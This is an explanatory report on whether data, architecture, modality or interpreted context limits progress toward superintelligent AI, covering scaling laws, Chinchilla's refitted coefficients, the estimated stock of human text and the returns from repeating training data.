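# What limits progress toward superintelligent AI: data, architecture, modality or interpreted context

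## What the four proposed limits are

Superintelligent AI would be more capable than large organizations of people across a very broad range of cognitive tasks. No such system exists. For about a decade, AI companies have improved their systems mainly by using larger models, more training data and more computing power. Researchers disagree about whether this approach can lead to superintelligence. Some doubters expect good training data to run short. Others blame the design of the models, or point to the way models learn mostly from text and little from sight, sound or physical action. Still others think that current models are often capable enough for a task but fail because they lack or misread the information it depends on.

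This report divides the possible limits into data, architecture, modality and context for convenience, but other writers divide them differently. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a long survey from Google DeepMind, lists seven possible bottlenecks, including the cost of chips and energy, the rising difficulty of research and deliberate political slowdown. Data and the current way of building neural networks each have their own entry on that list, but modality and context do not.

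### How a language model learns and works

Most of the argument concerns large language models, which take in text and produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. By 2020 the largest models had 175 billion parameters, and *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) credits a model of that size with showing that a language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. A model's architecture is how its parts are connected and how information passes between them. Nearly all leading models use the transformer, an architecture from 2017.

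Training begins with a stretch of text. The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training procedure looks up the one that did. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token:

loss = −log P(next token | preceding tokens)

The loss is about 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01. The procedure then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and moves on to more text. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the training compute. Dwarkesh's *The sample efficiency black hole* estimates that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, while a person hears and reads around 200 million words between birth and adulthood. The low end of that range is about fifty thousand times the human figure.

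Developers first train the model to predict text, then tune it to follow instructions. Next they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. Genewein and colleagues report that over the last year, these later stages have begun to use as much compute as the first, or more. The developers then freeze the parameters and release the model.

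From then on the model learns nothing lasting from its users. It can still respond to its context, the information supplied for the task, such as the request, earlier turns of the conversation, documents and search results. The context window is the most tokens it can take in at once. A November 2026 leaderboard in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, shows windows of about a million tokens for most of the leading models. Software around the model, called a harness, chooses what goes into the window, runs tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and keeps notes between steps. The system can also use decision-time compute, which is computation for reasoning, searching or checking before it commits to an answer.

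### Where each limit acts

*Context Scaling* (Qiu, 2026) expresses the whole arrangement as P(d | c), the probability of a decision d given a context c. The decision may be a single token, a chain of reasoning or an action such as running a program. The full form is P_θ(d | c), where θ (theta) stands for the parameters.

Data acts on θ, because training on different records produces different parameter values. Architecture fixes the form of P, which determines which patterns the parameters can express and how easily training finds them. Context is c, and once the parameters are frozen, events after training and information private to one user can affect the decision only through c.

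Modality, the kind of input or output, is harder to classify. Training on video as well as text changes θ, but a model that accepts images can also receive a photograph as part of c. Handling a new modality often doesn't require a different architecture, though people tend to assume it does and so confuse the two. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* points out that the transformer was designed for text but also works for sounds, images and the control of agents.

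Doubts about architecture often come with doubts about training. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a report from the news site Transformer, distinguishes researchers who think the structure of language models can never represent the world as people do from those who think the training method prevents models from learning as well as people. The training method could change while the architecture stays the same, so evidence against one is not automatically evidence against the other.

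### Superintelligence, and what would count as a bottleneck

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is much less capable than superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues use AGI for a system that performs at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. They define superintelligence by comparison with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, a group about the size of a research field, working for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligent system would reliably outperform such groups on virtually every kind of task people care about, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The definition limits the experts to 2010 technology because people with unlimited tools could build a superintelligence and give it the problem. AlphaGo, DeepMind's superhuman Go program, does not qualify as superintelligent because it plays only Go.

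The characterization is informal, as its authors acknowledge, and a system that matched human experts everywhere without surpassing them would fall between the two marks. Millions of copies of one model, working together, can also count as a single system. Even if a limit held each copy at human level, a large enough and fast enough collection of them might still reach superintelligence.

A bottleneck is the input whose increase would raise capability most while the other inputs stay fixed. Qiu proposes measuring this by dividing spending into a training budget, a decision-time budget and a budget for the machinery that gathers and selects context, and treating the system's usefulness as a function of all three, U(B_θ, B_d, B_c). To find the marginal return on context, an experimenter holds the model and the decision procedure fixed, spends a little more on context, and records the change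 in U. The same procedure works for the other two budgets. Qiu's article is a position paper and reports no new experiment.

The training budget covers data, architecture and training modalities together, so separating their effects takes further comparisons that change one at a time. Architecture doesn't come in units, so researchers can't add ten per cent more of it and measure the effect. The return on each input also depends on the others. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) defines ordinary scaling as the capability gained per added unit of compute while the data stay fixed, then examines how that rate changes when the data contain more signal that can be verified against the real world. If better data increase the capability gained from each unit of compute, a finding that compute is the bottleneck holds only for the data used to test it.

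Researchers disagree about what limits progress toward superintelligent AI. *From AGI to ASI* treats the question as open. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), compute came up as a limiting factor in eleven conversations and data in five. One participant saw no limit except perhaps data, which "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you". Two others thought that AI systems already produce plenty of ideas and that the hard part is telling the good ones from the bad. The interviews show a range of views, but they were specifically about automating AI research, and the number of mentions is a crude measure of importance.

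Genewein and colleagues call an obstacle that slows progress without stopping it a friction, and one that would hold progress on a plateau for years or longer a blocker. They estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes three years. An obstacle that cut growth to threefold a year would stretch the wait to a little over six years, which makes it a friction, though a serious one. They think the data shortage may well be a friction too, because simulations and model-generated data could fill much of the gap. Much of the disagreement over limits arises because one person means a friction and another thinks they mean a blocker.

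### What "interpreted context" means

Data, architecture and modality are standard terms in the field, but "interpreted context" is not. The working definition here is context whose relevance and meaning for the task the system has worked out. The word "interpreted" is included because a document in the context window doesn't help if the model overlooks it or mistakes what it is about.

On a practical definition, a system has interpreted its context when it has obtained the relevant information and uses it correctly. Qiu calls the resulting benefit effective-context value. It is a model's average score on a task with the context in question, minus the same model's average score on that task with a baseline context. This measure does not depend on what, if anything, the model understands. Information can fail to help for several reasons, such as never reaching the model or reaching it but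 going unused, and each makes the difference in scores smaller than it should be.

The philosophical reading is more demanding, because it holds that signs have meaning only for an agent that relates them to the world. *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* starts from the observation that words have no meaning of their own and acquire it through use in particular situations. "This is a very insightful paper", for example, can be praise or sarcasm. Context in this broad sense includes behaviour and imagination, whereas a language model receives only co-text, the words around other words. The neuroscientist Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of *From AGI to ASI*, takes a related position. As Genewein and colleagues summarize it, symbols need an experiencing agent that maps physical reality onto them and back again, and computation alone cannot supply one.

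A system could pass every practical test and still fail the philosophical one, but that failure might not limit what it can do. The two readings make different predictions only if the missing relation to the world eventually prevents the system from achieving something. The abstraction barrier is an attempt to identify such a limit. It is the hypothesis that systems trained on human concepts cannot form fundamentally new ones from raw data.

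DiSanto (2023) gives the nearest earlier statement of the context view in *Beyond Interpretable Benchmarks*. He argues that the obstacle to general intelligence lies in how machines gather and process contextual information, not in their underlying structure. People, he writes, absorb experience continuously and without effort and sense at once which events matter, whereas a model receives only what somebody chose to put in its dataset. This contrast is fair, but his argument for ruling out architecture is weak. It rests on the claim that artificial networks already process information much as brains do, and a broad resemblance in structure is not enough to support that conclusion. An inability to learn continuously from experience could just as well be a fault of the design.

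### One failure, four remedies

Suppose a company's software relies on a library, a package of ready-made code that other people maintain. In September 2026 the maintainers release a new version that removes the old command for opening a database connection. A programmer at the company asks a coding assistant for code to open a connection. The assistant writes clean code that calls the old command, and the program crashes. The assistant's reasoning is sound, but its code is for a version of the library that the company no longer uses.

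Failures like this are routine because every model has a knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data end. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a cutoff of June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. Qiu gives the current revision of a code repository as a standard example of information a capable model needs but may lack.

More training data would help if it included the new version. A model trained on records up to October would have learned the new command, and every user of the library would benefit. But the fix would last only until the next release, and it would not help with the company's private code, which no training set contains. More examples of the old command could even hurt, since they would strengthen the tendency that caused the crash.

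A new architecture could help the assistant retain the news that the library had changed, but the news itself would still have to come from elsewhere. Today's models are frozen, so a programmer who corrects the assistant on Monday may have to correct it again on Tuesday unless the harness has saved a note. A model capable of continual learning, meaning lasting learning from experience after its main training has ended, would need the correction only once. Genewein and colleagues list this ability among the ingredients that current systems lack.

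Another modality adds little here if it only provides a new kind of input. A screenshot of the version number carries the same information as the text file it appears in. The ability to act helps more, because an assistant that can run its own code will see the crash and may find the cause. Even then, it depends on the error message, which arrives as text and becomes part of the context for the next attempt.

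Better context fixes the fault immediately. The company's repository almost certainly contains a file that names the library version, and the maintainers will have published a list of changes. Adding a few lines from these to c raises the probability of the correct command without changing θ, and they fit easily in a million-token window. The assistant still has to interpret the context, because the same repository may hold old documentation and code that use the abandoned command. It has to recognize that the version file determines which command applies.

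The example favors the context view because the missing fact exists, is written down, and is short. If the programmer had asked for a faster method of sorting records than anyone has yet discovered, no file would contain the answer, and the other three candidates would look much stronger.

### The strongest systems in November 2026

By late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests, with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The same report says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. Rankings depend heavily on the test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on their benchmark of 206 professional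 tasks but rate it poor at software engineering. Models still recall plain facts unreliably. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) gives a best score of 54 on a test that runs from −100 to +100 and tracks both knowledge and invented answers.

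## The case that scale drives progress

Supporters of scaling think AI becomes more capable mainly because developers use more compute to train larger models on more data. They don't claim that any one of these inputs is enough by itself. They cite a long record of progress when the inputs grow together, and formulas that have predicted part of that progress.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known statement of this view is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton. He argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that can use more computation have far outperformed methods that build in human knowledge. The underlying cause is the falling price of computing. During a project of a few years, researchers treat their computing power as roughly fixed, so adding their own knowledge of the problem looks like the best way to improve results.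 Over a slightly longer period, computing becomes far cheaper, and simpler methods that can use more of it outperform the ones built on that knowledge.

Sutton's first example is chess. The program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Go followed the same course about twenty years later, though its programs also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers once looked for edges and simple solid shapes, but later switched to neural networks that learn their own features. Sutton writes that in each case the built-in knowledge helped at first, then stopped helping and eventually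 got in the way. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to improve without limit as computation grows.

Sutton chose the four fields himself, so they are suggestive evidence rather than a test. The lesson also fits language models less neatly than people often suppose. They use a general learning method and a great deal of compute, as he recommends, but they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and he wanted "agents that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered."

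Genewein and colleagues add that progress requires efficient search methods as well as compute. If intelligence is largely search, through possible models when learning and through possible futures when planning, then more compute should mean more intelligence. But brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic domain, including chess, because the possibilities multiply faster than any computer can examine them. The breakthroughs came from making search more efficient, for instance with a learned estimate of which positions are worth exploring, though compute still mattered enormously.

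### From a pattern to a formula

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error, or loss, from its parameters, training data or compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues made these laws central to the field in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, and measured the loss on text the models had not seen.

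The loss fell along power laws, so each doubling of an input multiplied the loss by the same factor. Doubling the parameters cut it by about 5 per cent when data and compute were plentiful. Doubling the data cut it by about 6 per cent when data was the scarce input. The network's proportions mattered much less. A transformer with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This supports the view that scale matters more than fine details of design, but it provides little evidence about radically different architectures because nearly all the models were transformers.

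Kaplan and colleagues also found that returns diminish if either parameters or data stay fixed while the other grows. They still recommended using most new compute to train larger models. For a tenfold increase in compute, their results implied a model about 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much data. Developers followed the same general approach. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

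Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) concluded that these models were much too large for the amount of text they were trained on. The DeepMind team trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best balance between model size and data in three ways. First they fixed the model sizes and varied the length of training. Next they fixed the compute budget and varied the model size to find the lowest loss. Finally they fitted one formula to all the results. All three methods suggested increasing parameters and data in roughly equal proportion. With ten times the compute, a developer should use about three times as many parameters and three times as much data.

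They tested the advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it answered 67.6 per cent correctly, against 60.0 per cent for Gopher. On 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench, it averaged 65.1 per cent, against 54.4 per cent for Gopher. Chinchilla also used a slightly different training algorithm and way of splitting text into tokens, so the higher scores may partly reflect those changes. Only these two runs tested the prediction at large scale.

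Part of the disagreement with Kaplan came from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters and normally shrinks towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models, so measurements taken partway through a run came before the rate had fallen, which made training on less data look worse than it was. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also describes later work on the Kaplan team's parameter counts, which left out the parameters used to represent the vocabulary. The study then altered parts of the Chinchilla analysis and found that Chinchilla's guidance held up.

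The resulting rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio minimizes loss only for a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model trained on more data, because each answer costs less to produce.

### What more data can and cannot do

Hoffmann and colleagues wrote their law as:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

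L is the predicted loss, averaged over tokens. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have, because a sentence can usually continue in several ways. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters. The constant A sets the size of this term, and the exponent α (alpha) sets how quickly it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text for a limited number of steps. B and β (beta) affect this term in the same way that A and α affect the previous one.

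The original coefficients were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a study by Epoch AI, recovered 240 of the training results from the coloured dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early, as one of the original paper's lead authors later confirmed. Rounding the published numbers also made the predictions worse. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

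For Chinchilla, N is 70 billion, and N raised to the power α is about 5,915. Dividing 482.01 by this gives 0.081. D is 1.4 trillion, D raised to the power β is about 27,740, and the data term comes to 0.075. The predicted loss is therefore 1.8172 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.974. If D grows without limit, the last term vanishes and the loss falls to about 1.899. Other choices of N and D give these results:

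| Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 |
| 70 billion | unlimited | 1.899 |
| unlimited | 1.4 trillion | 1.892 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 |
| unlimited | unlimited | 1.817 |

Data alone is insufficient because the formula predicts that a 70-billion-parameter model's loss will never fall below 1.899, which is E + A/N^α, however much text of this kind it is trained on. A larger model lowers this limit by reducing A/N^α, which more data cannot change. The main quantitative argument for increasing model size and data together is that a tenfold increase in both, which takes about a hundred times the compute, gives a lower loss than an infinite increase in either one.

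E, in the last row, measures how unpredictable the text is. A superintelligent reader still could not predict every word a stranger chose, so even this row does not set a limit on intelligence.

The correction by Besiroglu and colleagues lowers the estimated benefit of more data. With the original unrounded coefficients, the data term for Chinchilla would be 0.142, nearly twice the corrected figure. The new values are uncertain too. The standard error of E alone is 0.03, and all the fitted models had at most about 16 billion parameters, so a calculation with unlimited data extrapolates far beyond the experiments.

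The formula may also change. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law that combines Chinchilla's exponents with a feature of Kaplan's formula, in which the effects of parameters and data interact instead of adding up. On one full set of training runs, its error in extrapolating to larger models was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's. The exact value of the remaining loss therefore depends on the law used, though Kaplan's formula also leaves an error that only a larger model can reduce.

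Nobody has a settled explanation of why these laws hold, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the reason for the power-law decline as unclear. Without a theory, researchers can't say in advance where the pattern should stop. But Kaplan and colleagues recognized that their own trends would eventually contradict each other, because data grew so slowly under their recommendation. They estimated that this would happen at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, with an error of up to ten times in either direction. The Chinchilla recipe avoids that contradiction by increasing data much faster, which requires far more text.

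### Why lower error is not the same as more capability

Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with whether a model can solve a hard problem. Suppose one token in a thousand decides whether an answer is right. Raising the probability of the correct choice there from 0.1 to 0.9 would make the model much more useful, but it would lower the average loss by only about 0.002, a reduction the model could also achieve by getting slightly better at predicting punctuation.

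Chinchilla and Gopher show how loose the connection between loss and ability is. With the corrected coefficients, the formula predicts a loss of about 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla, a difference of little more than 1 per cent. Chinchilla's MMLU score was 7.6 percentage points higher, but it did worse than Gopher in four subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. A scaling law can therefore predict the average loss very well without predicting which abilities will improve.

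Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth changes in loss might hide large qualitative changes in what models can do. In 2022, Wei and colleagues collected many apparent cases, which they called "emergent abilities". They defined these as abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have, and that therefore could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On some tasks, performance stayed close to chance as models grew, then rose sharply.

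Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and earns a point only if all ten are right. If each token independently has a 0.5 probability of being right, the model scores 0.1 per cent. The score rises to 11 per cent at a probability of 0.8, 35 per cent at 0.9 and 90 per cent at 0.99. Accuracy on each token may have improved steadily even though the score appears to jump. A measure that gives credit for partly correct answers would show a smoother rise.

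Genewein and colleagues accept that at least some of the apparent jumps may be artefacts of this kind. It is still unclear whether all of them are. The answer matters more for forecasting than for the general case for scale, because larger models do better on either account. Jumps that are artefacts can still matter in practice. A program with one wrong command may not run at all, so an all-or-nothing score can be the right one for its user. Gradual progress on each step can still produce a fairly abrupt change in which whole jobs a system can finish.

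### Reinforcement learning and decision-time compute

Until 2024, scaling mostly meant running the first stage of training for longer, on larger models. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), that stage used about a hundred times as much compute for most language models as all later stages combined. Around September 2024, developers found ways to scale up the later stages effectively, especially reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length before answering. Tripling the compute for this later training became at least as useful as tripling it for the first stage.

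Scaling up later training was also much cheaper than scaling up the first stage. When later training takes only 1 per cent of the budget, tripling it adds about 2 per cent to the total cost, while tripling the first stage adds about 200 per cent. Epoch AI estimated that the new techniques could match a model's performance using roughly a tenth of the first-stage compute, though it based the figure on limited data and the saving varies between tests. This was still scaling, but of a part of training that had previously been small. The cost advantage could not last long, because by one estimate the compute for later training was growing tenfold every four months. Once later training takes up a large share of the total, tripling it costs almost as much as tripling everything.

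The effect appears in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into a single scale so that researchers can compare models evaluated on different tests. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 in June 2024, GPT-5 150 in August 2025, and Claude Fable 5 162 in June 2026. Epoch AI finds that since September 2024 the best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

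Some pairs of models on the index come close to controlled comparisons. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its model V3 in December 2024, then used reinforcement learning on the same underlying model to produce R1 the following month. V3 scores 133 and R1 scores 140. Alibaba released two versions of one Qwen3 model in July 2025. The version trained to reason at length scores 145, and the other scores 139. Neither increase can have come from more parameters. But in both pairs the better model had different training and also wrote out more reasoning when answering, so the scores don't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of decision-time compute.

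OpenAI's "Pro" models use more computation on each answer, so comparing them with the standard models gives a better idea of what decision-time compute adds by itself. GPT-5 Pro scores only 0.3 points above GPT-5 on the index, and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 3 points above GPT-5.5. These gains are small, and the margins of error overlap in the second case. They come from adding computation to models that already reason at length, so they don't show how much worse those models would be without any reasoning.

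Simple probability explains both the promise of decision-time compute and its limits. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, and its attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. Twenty-two attempts give 90 per cent, so the early attempts add much more than the later ones. The system also needs a way to recognize the correct answer, such as running a program against a set of tests. Repetition does not help if the model has no chance of finding the solution. More training can raise the chance of success on each attempt, so the two kinds of compute complement each other even though they compete for the same resources. A very large model also uses more compute on every attempt, which is one reason Genewein and colleagues expect model sizes to grow more slowly than compute.

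### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the cause of progress

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 six months later. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5's final training run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although each earlier generation of GPT had used about a hundred times more than the one before. On the capabilities index, GPT-4.5 scores 138 and GPT-5 scores 150. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how the reversal in compute seemed to confirm headlines declaring scaling dead.

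The evidence doesn't support such a broad conclusion. In the blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used eight Llama 3 models as a natural experiment. Meta released them within eight months in 2024, in sizes from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, so differences in technique should have been small. tmychow estimated how test results improve with the compute used in pre-training, the first stage of training, then applied the estimate to GPT-4.5, which used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the trend predicted. On this account, scaling up pre-training still worked, but OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models.

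Competition helps explain the choice. Epoch AI thinks that applying the new training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments, data and time than OpenAI could spare while rivals were ahead in coding. It expected GPT-6 to return to larger training runs. The comparison also covers only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute once experiments are included. And if a larger model generates training data for a smaller one, it's unclear whether the compute used to train the larger model should count towards the smaller model's total.

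The pair therefore counts against the simple claim that a better model needs a bigger final training run. OpenAI was using more compute for research and reasoning, so the pair is still consistent with the wider claim that progress depends on growing compute. The wider claim is harder to test, since a supporter can count almost any improvement as a new use of compute.

A rising index can't show whether scale drives progress, because the inputs rise together. Between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, OpenAI changed the size of the training run, the reinforcement learning, the data for it and the amount of reasoning per answer, and the index records only the combined result. The problem is clearer over a longer period. Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, scores 142 on the index, while Meta's Llama 3.1, released 21 months earlier with about 13 times as many parameters (405 billion), scores 129. Better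 data, better algorithms and longer reasoning could all have contributed, but the scores alone don't show how much each did.

Comparisons within a single family are more informative. The Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters score 115, 125 and 129. They came out together, so their scores are fairly good evidence that size helps when little else changes. The scores also suggest diminishing returns, although the error margins are wide.

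How fast capability is growing depends partly on the units used to measure it. In a study of whether progress has sped up, one measure Epoch AI uses is the length of task that a model completes half the time, which comes from the research organization METR. Epoch plots the logarithm of that length, and progress forms an approximately straight line. Plotted in hours, the same results would form a steep curve. A supporter of scaling can say that task length doubles at regular intervals, while a sceptic can point to the logarithm and see steady gains that require exponentially growing inputs. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither unit measures how close a system is to outperforming a large organization.

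### From human-level systems to superintelligence

Scale can also mean running more copies of a model. Genewein and colleagues consider millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, each running orders of magnitude faster as compute grows. They find it hard to deny that these copies together would amount to superintelligence.

The numbers are less fanciful than they sound, given their estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. Over a decade, that would be a ten-billion-fold increase, enough to run ten billion copies for every one running today, which is more than the number of people on Earth. They estimate that even with no growth in investment, better chips and algorithms would cut the compute cost of a fixed job at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Copies also have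 advantages over human recruits, because a developer can duplicate one that has already learned a skill, and the copies can share what they learn directly.

Their standard for superintelligence, thirty thousand experts working for ten years, amounts to 300,000 years of human work. A million systems, each working ten times as fast as a person, would do ten million years of work every year. Measured by labour alone, they would pass that standard in less than two weeks.

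The argument is weakest where it assumes that more labour will lead to more achievement. A system at the level of the median person is not an expert, and a very large crowd with an ordinary grasp of mathematics may never find a proof that one good mathematician would. Human organizations also benefit from members who know different things, and Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether a collection of near-identical models would gain in the same way. Training copies in different specialties might supply the variety, and the first human-level systems would already exceed people in many skills. But adding workers can't speed up some work, because each step has to wait for the one before it or for a physical experiment.

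Progress from scale also depends on how long the growth can continue. Moore (2022), in *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, objected that exponential increases in parameters and data had produced only linear gains in performance. Extrapolating from Google's PaLM, he calculated that perfect scores on a range of English tasks would require about a hundred times its compute and cost $1 billion, which seemed infeasible to him. Companies have since proved willing to spend more than he expected. Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, cost around $500 million. Genewein and colleagues report that the largest training runs grow fourfold each year, a rate at which a hundredfold increase takes less than three and a half years. Moore's underlying objection is stronger than his forecast, because steady gains that depend on exponential growth will slow when the growth does.

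Training data would have to keep growing along with money and chips. Hoffmann and colleagues project that a model with 10 trillion parameters should train on about 216 trillion tokens, more than 150 times as many as Chinchilla. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality human text will run out later this decade.

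## The case that data is the limit

People who see data as the limit accept that scale has driven progress so far. They doubt that progress can continue this way, because each larger model needs more text and people don't write fast enough to supply it. Some also argue that even an endless supply of human writing would only teach a system what people already know.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

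Forethought distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. A shortage of quantity means developers need more of what they already have, such as encyclopedia articles or programming exercises of a familiar difficulty. A shortage of quality means they have examples of a skill but need better ones. For example, a developer with plenty of student attempts at hard mathematics problems may need expert solutions with every step written out. A shortage of coverage means the dataset has no examples of the skill. It might hold thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but no record of how an analyst builds one.

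Collecting more data of the same kind solves only the shortage of quantity. The Chinchilla formula measures data by the number of tokens, D, and treats their quality and coverage as fixed. If one document in a million describes a skill, a collection ten times as large will contain about ten times as many descriptions, but it will probably still lack any skill that no document in the original describes. A million more mediocre proofs mostly teach a model to write mediocre proofs. This is why OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. The bankers can produce only a tiny amount of text compared with the web, but it shows expert work from start to finish.

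### How much human text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) compared the stock of public human text with the amount that the largest training runs use in *Will we run out of data?* They estimated that Google's index covers about 250 billion web pages, averaging 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At about 4 bytes per token, that is roughly 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allowed for the uncertainty in each figure gave a median of 510 trillion, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

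Much web text is too poor to use. The researchers judged from filtering experiments that developers could train on between 10 and 40 per cent of it after removing duplicates. They then raised the estimate because a model can learn from the same text several times. For example, keeping a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens and counting each three times gives 306 trillion. They estimated this "effective stock" at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

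The largest training datasets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the largest would hold about 330 trillion in 2028. The full forecast also allowed for slower growth in compute. Its median year for a single training run to use the whole stock was 2028, with an 80 per cent interval of 2026 to 2032. The date becomes 2027 if developers reduce running costs by training on five times as many tokens per parameter as Chinchilla's rule recommends.

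At this rate of growth, a very large new source of text would not last long. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that private messages and closed social media platforms could bring the total to about 3,000 trillion tokens, roughly six times the searchable web. That would delay the shortage by only a year and a half, and using the messages would be a grave violation of privacy. Paying people to write more would not help much either. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

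The forecast has already changed substantially. In 2022, Epoch AI predicted that high-quality text would run out in 2024. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training material than collections of books and scientific papers, which increased the estimated stock of good text fivefold. They also found that models can be trained on the same text more than once with little loss, which increased the estimate by a further factor of two to five. In *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, Epoch AI still expected that training runs could use up public human-written text before 2030, but it thought data as a whole would last because developers could also use images, video, audio and model-generated text. Estimates of the stock depend on what data developers know how to use, so further discoveries could delay the date again.

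Models could keep improving after developers have used all the available text. Even if the stock stays at 300 trillion tokens, developers can train larger models to reduce the part of the loss that comes from having too few parameters. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that this could deliver gains equivalent to a further hundredfold increase in compute under the usual approach to scaling before progress levelled off.

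### Training on the same text again

The claim that models can train on the same text more than once rests largely on experiments by Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained over 400 transformers, with 10 million to 8.7 billion parameters, on samples of web text. In one set of runs, they kept compute fixed and varied how much of the text was new. They trained the largest model for either one pass over 178 billion different tokens or four passes over 44 billion. The loss was only 0.5 per cent higher with the repeated text.

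They summarized the results in a formula for how much new text the repeated text is worth:

D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of repetitions after the first pass. D′ is the amount of new text that would be equally useful, and it replaces D in the Chinchilla formula. R\* is a fitted constant that sets how quickly repetition loses its value, and it came out at about 15. While R is much smaller than this, D′ is close to U(1 + R), which means that a repeated token is worth nearly as much as a new one. The benefit of each further pass then shrinks exponentially:

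| Passes over the same text | Equivalent passes over new text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| unlimited | 16.0 |

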